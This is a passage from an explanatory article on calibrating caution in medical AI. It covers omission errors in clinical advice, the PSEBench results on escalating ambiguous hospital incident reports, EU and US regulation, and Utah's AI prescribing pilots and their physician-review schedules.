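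A doctor may not notice that a scan is missing from a confident plan, but can look into it if the plan includes "I don't know whether this patient needs a scan." Making a model avoid statements that might be wrong could therefore increase omissions, the most common kind of severe error. Instructions to be complete improved the general-purpose models but made the medical tools slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models. In terms of the threshold, D is often well below zero in medicine. But these patients had a specialist who would reply, so the alternative to the model's advice was usually waiting for care rather than going without it.

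The omission figures may also be too high. The grader, a language model, often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues caution that the percentages describe the chosen cases and are not rates of harm to real patients.

### Cases that should go to a person

Sometimes the best answer is that a person should decide. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize such cases. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of harmful event to the state, and safety staff read incident reports to decide which ones qualify. The benchmark has 5,074 invented reports based on real incidents. In 257 of them, the facts are complete but the state's policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself, so the right verdict is "uncertain"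 and the case should go to a person.

| Model | Verdicts right, all cases | Ambiguous cases escalated | Ambiguous cases called "reportable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 7.8% | 72.4% |

GPT-5's overall accuracy is only 4.4 percentage points below GPT-5.5's, but it almost never escalates an ambiguous case. Those cases make up about 5% of the benchmark, so a model that never escalated could still score about 95%. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference in how the two models handle ambiguous cases.

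When models failed to escalate a doubtful event, they usually classified it as reportable. That may be less harmful than the opposite mistake, since reporting a doubtful event is better than leaving a serious one unreported. But safety staff then can't tell the doubtful cases from the clear ones, and false alarms take up their time.

In another 1,362 reports, Han and colleagues left out a fact that the verdict depended on but let the model ask for it. GPT-5 asked nothing in 26.2% of these cases, and MedGemma, a model with medical training, asked nothing in 99.7%. Real incident reports are messier than these invented ones, but two safety experts reviewed 30 of the reports with missing facts and agreed that all 30 were ambiguous.

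### How European and American rules set the balance

The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act sets no confidence thresholds, and developers still have to work out what is appropriate for each use. The accuracy duty also does not limit how often a system may decline to help, so it does little to prevent over-caution.

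These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage. The later one applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

American law gives more weight to whether someone can check the software's advice. Software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify, and software for emergencies that leave no time for review generally doesn't either.

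The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. This approach relies on professionals to catch the software's errors when they can see its reasons. The trials in Pakistan and Kenya suggest that clinicians can misjudge advice even when they are able to check it.

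### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporarily relaxed state rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to allow a test if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has excluded controlled substances and emergency care from every prescribing pilot.

One Utah pilot lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. The system can choose only from approved creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. In another pilot, Legion Health uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Physicians review less in both pilots as evidence builds up, but accounts of Nolla's review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah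 Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each prescription at first. In the state's general account, two physicians must approve each one at first, but later reviews are less frequent.

| Pilot | Before prescriptions go out | Next stage | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion | A physician reviews the first 250 and must agree with more than 98% | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99% | Random monthly sample |
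| Nolla, from the state's account | Two physicians approve every prescription | Weekly review afterwards, once agreement reaches 95% over hundreds of cases | Monthly audit of at least 10% |
| Nolla, from ASCO AI in Oncology | A physician approves prescriptions for 100 patients | Daily review afterwards, for 500 patients | Weekly review of a sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows Legion at most four disagreements with physicians in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. Reviewing this many cases can't rule out rare dangerous errors. If physicians find none in 250 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it wouldn't meet the 99% standard in the dose example. A physician's agreement also doesn't prove that a prescription is right, especially if the physician sees the AI's choice first.

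An average can also hide a medicine that the system handles badly. Utah addressed this in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before it could ask for lighter review. It now has to complete 250 in each group of medicines, and each group moves to lighter review separately.

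The state has also tried to keep companies from profiting from too little caution. Its agreements treat referring a case to a person as the system working correctly, and they aim to ensure that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla's parent company bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla therefore has more reason to consider harm to patients when it decides how cautious the system should be.

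Federal law could still impose stricter requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Researchers have asked the same about Doctronic, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

Doctors and the state also disagree about the value of abstaining. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board warned that patients who renew medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

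State officials acknowledged in their office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that access to a patient's full health record would improve decisions about renewing prescriptions, but they put more weight on the harm of patients going without medication. They recommended strongly encouraging patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, without refusing renewals to those who decline.

If a refused patient soon sees a doctor, the board's caution does little harm and may catch a problem. If the patient runs out of medicine, D is well below zero and the AI needs less certainty to justify a renewal. Early results don't show which is more common. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. To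 settle the dispute, the state would need to find out what happens to patients the system turns away.
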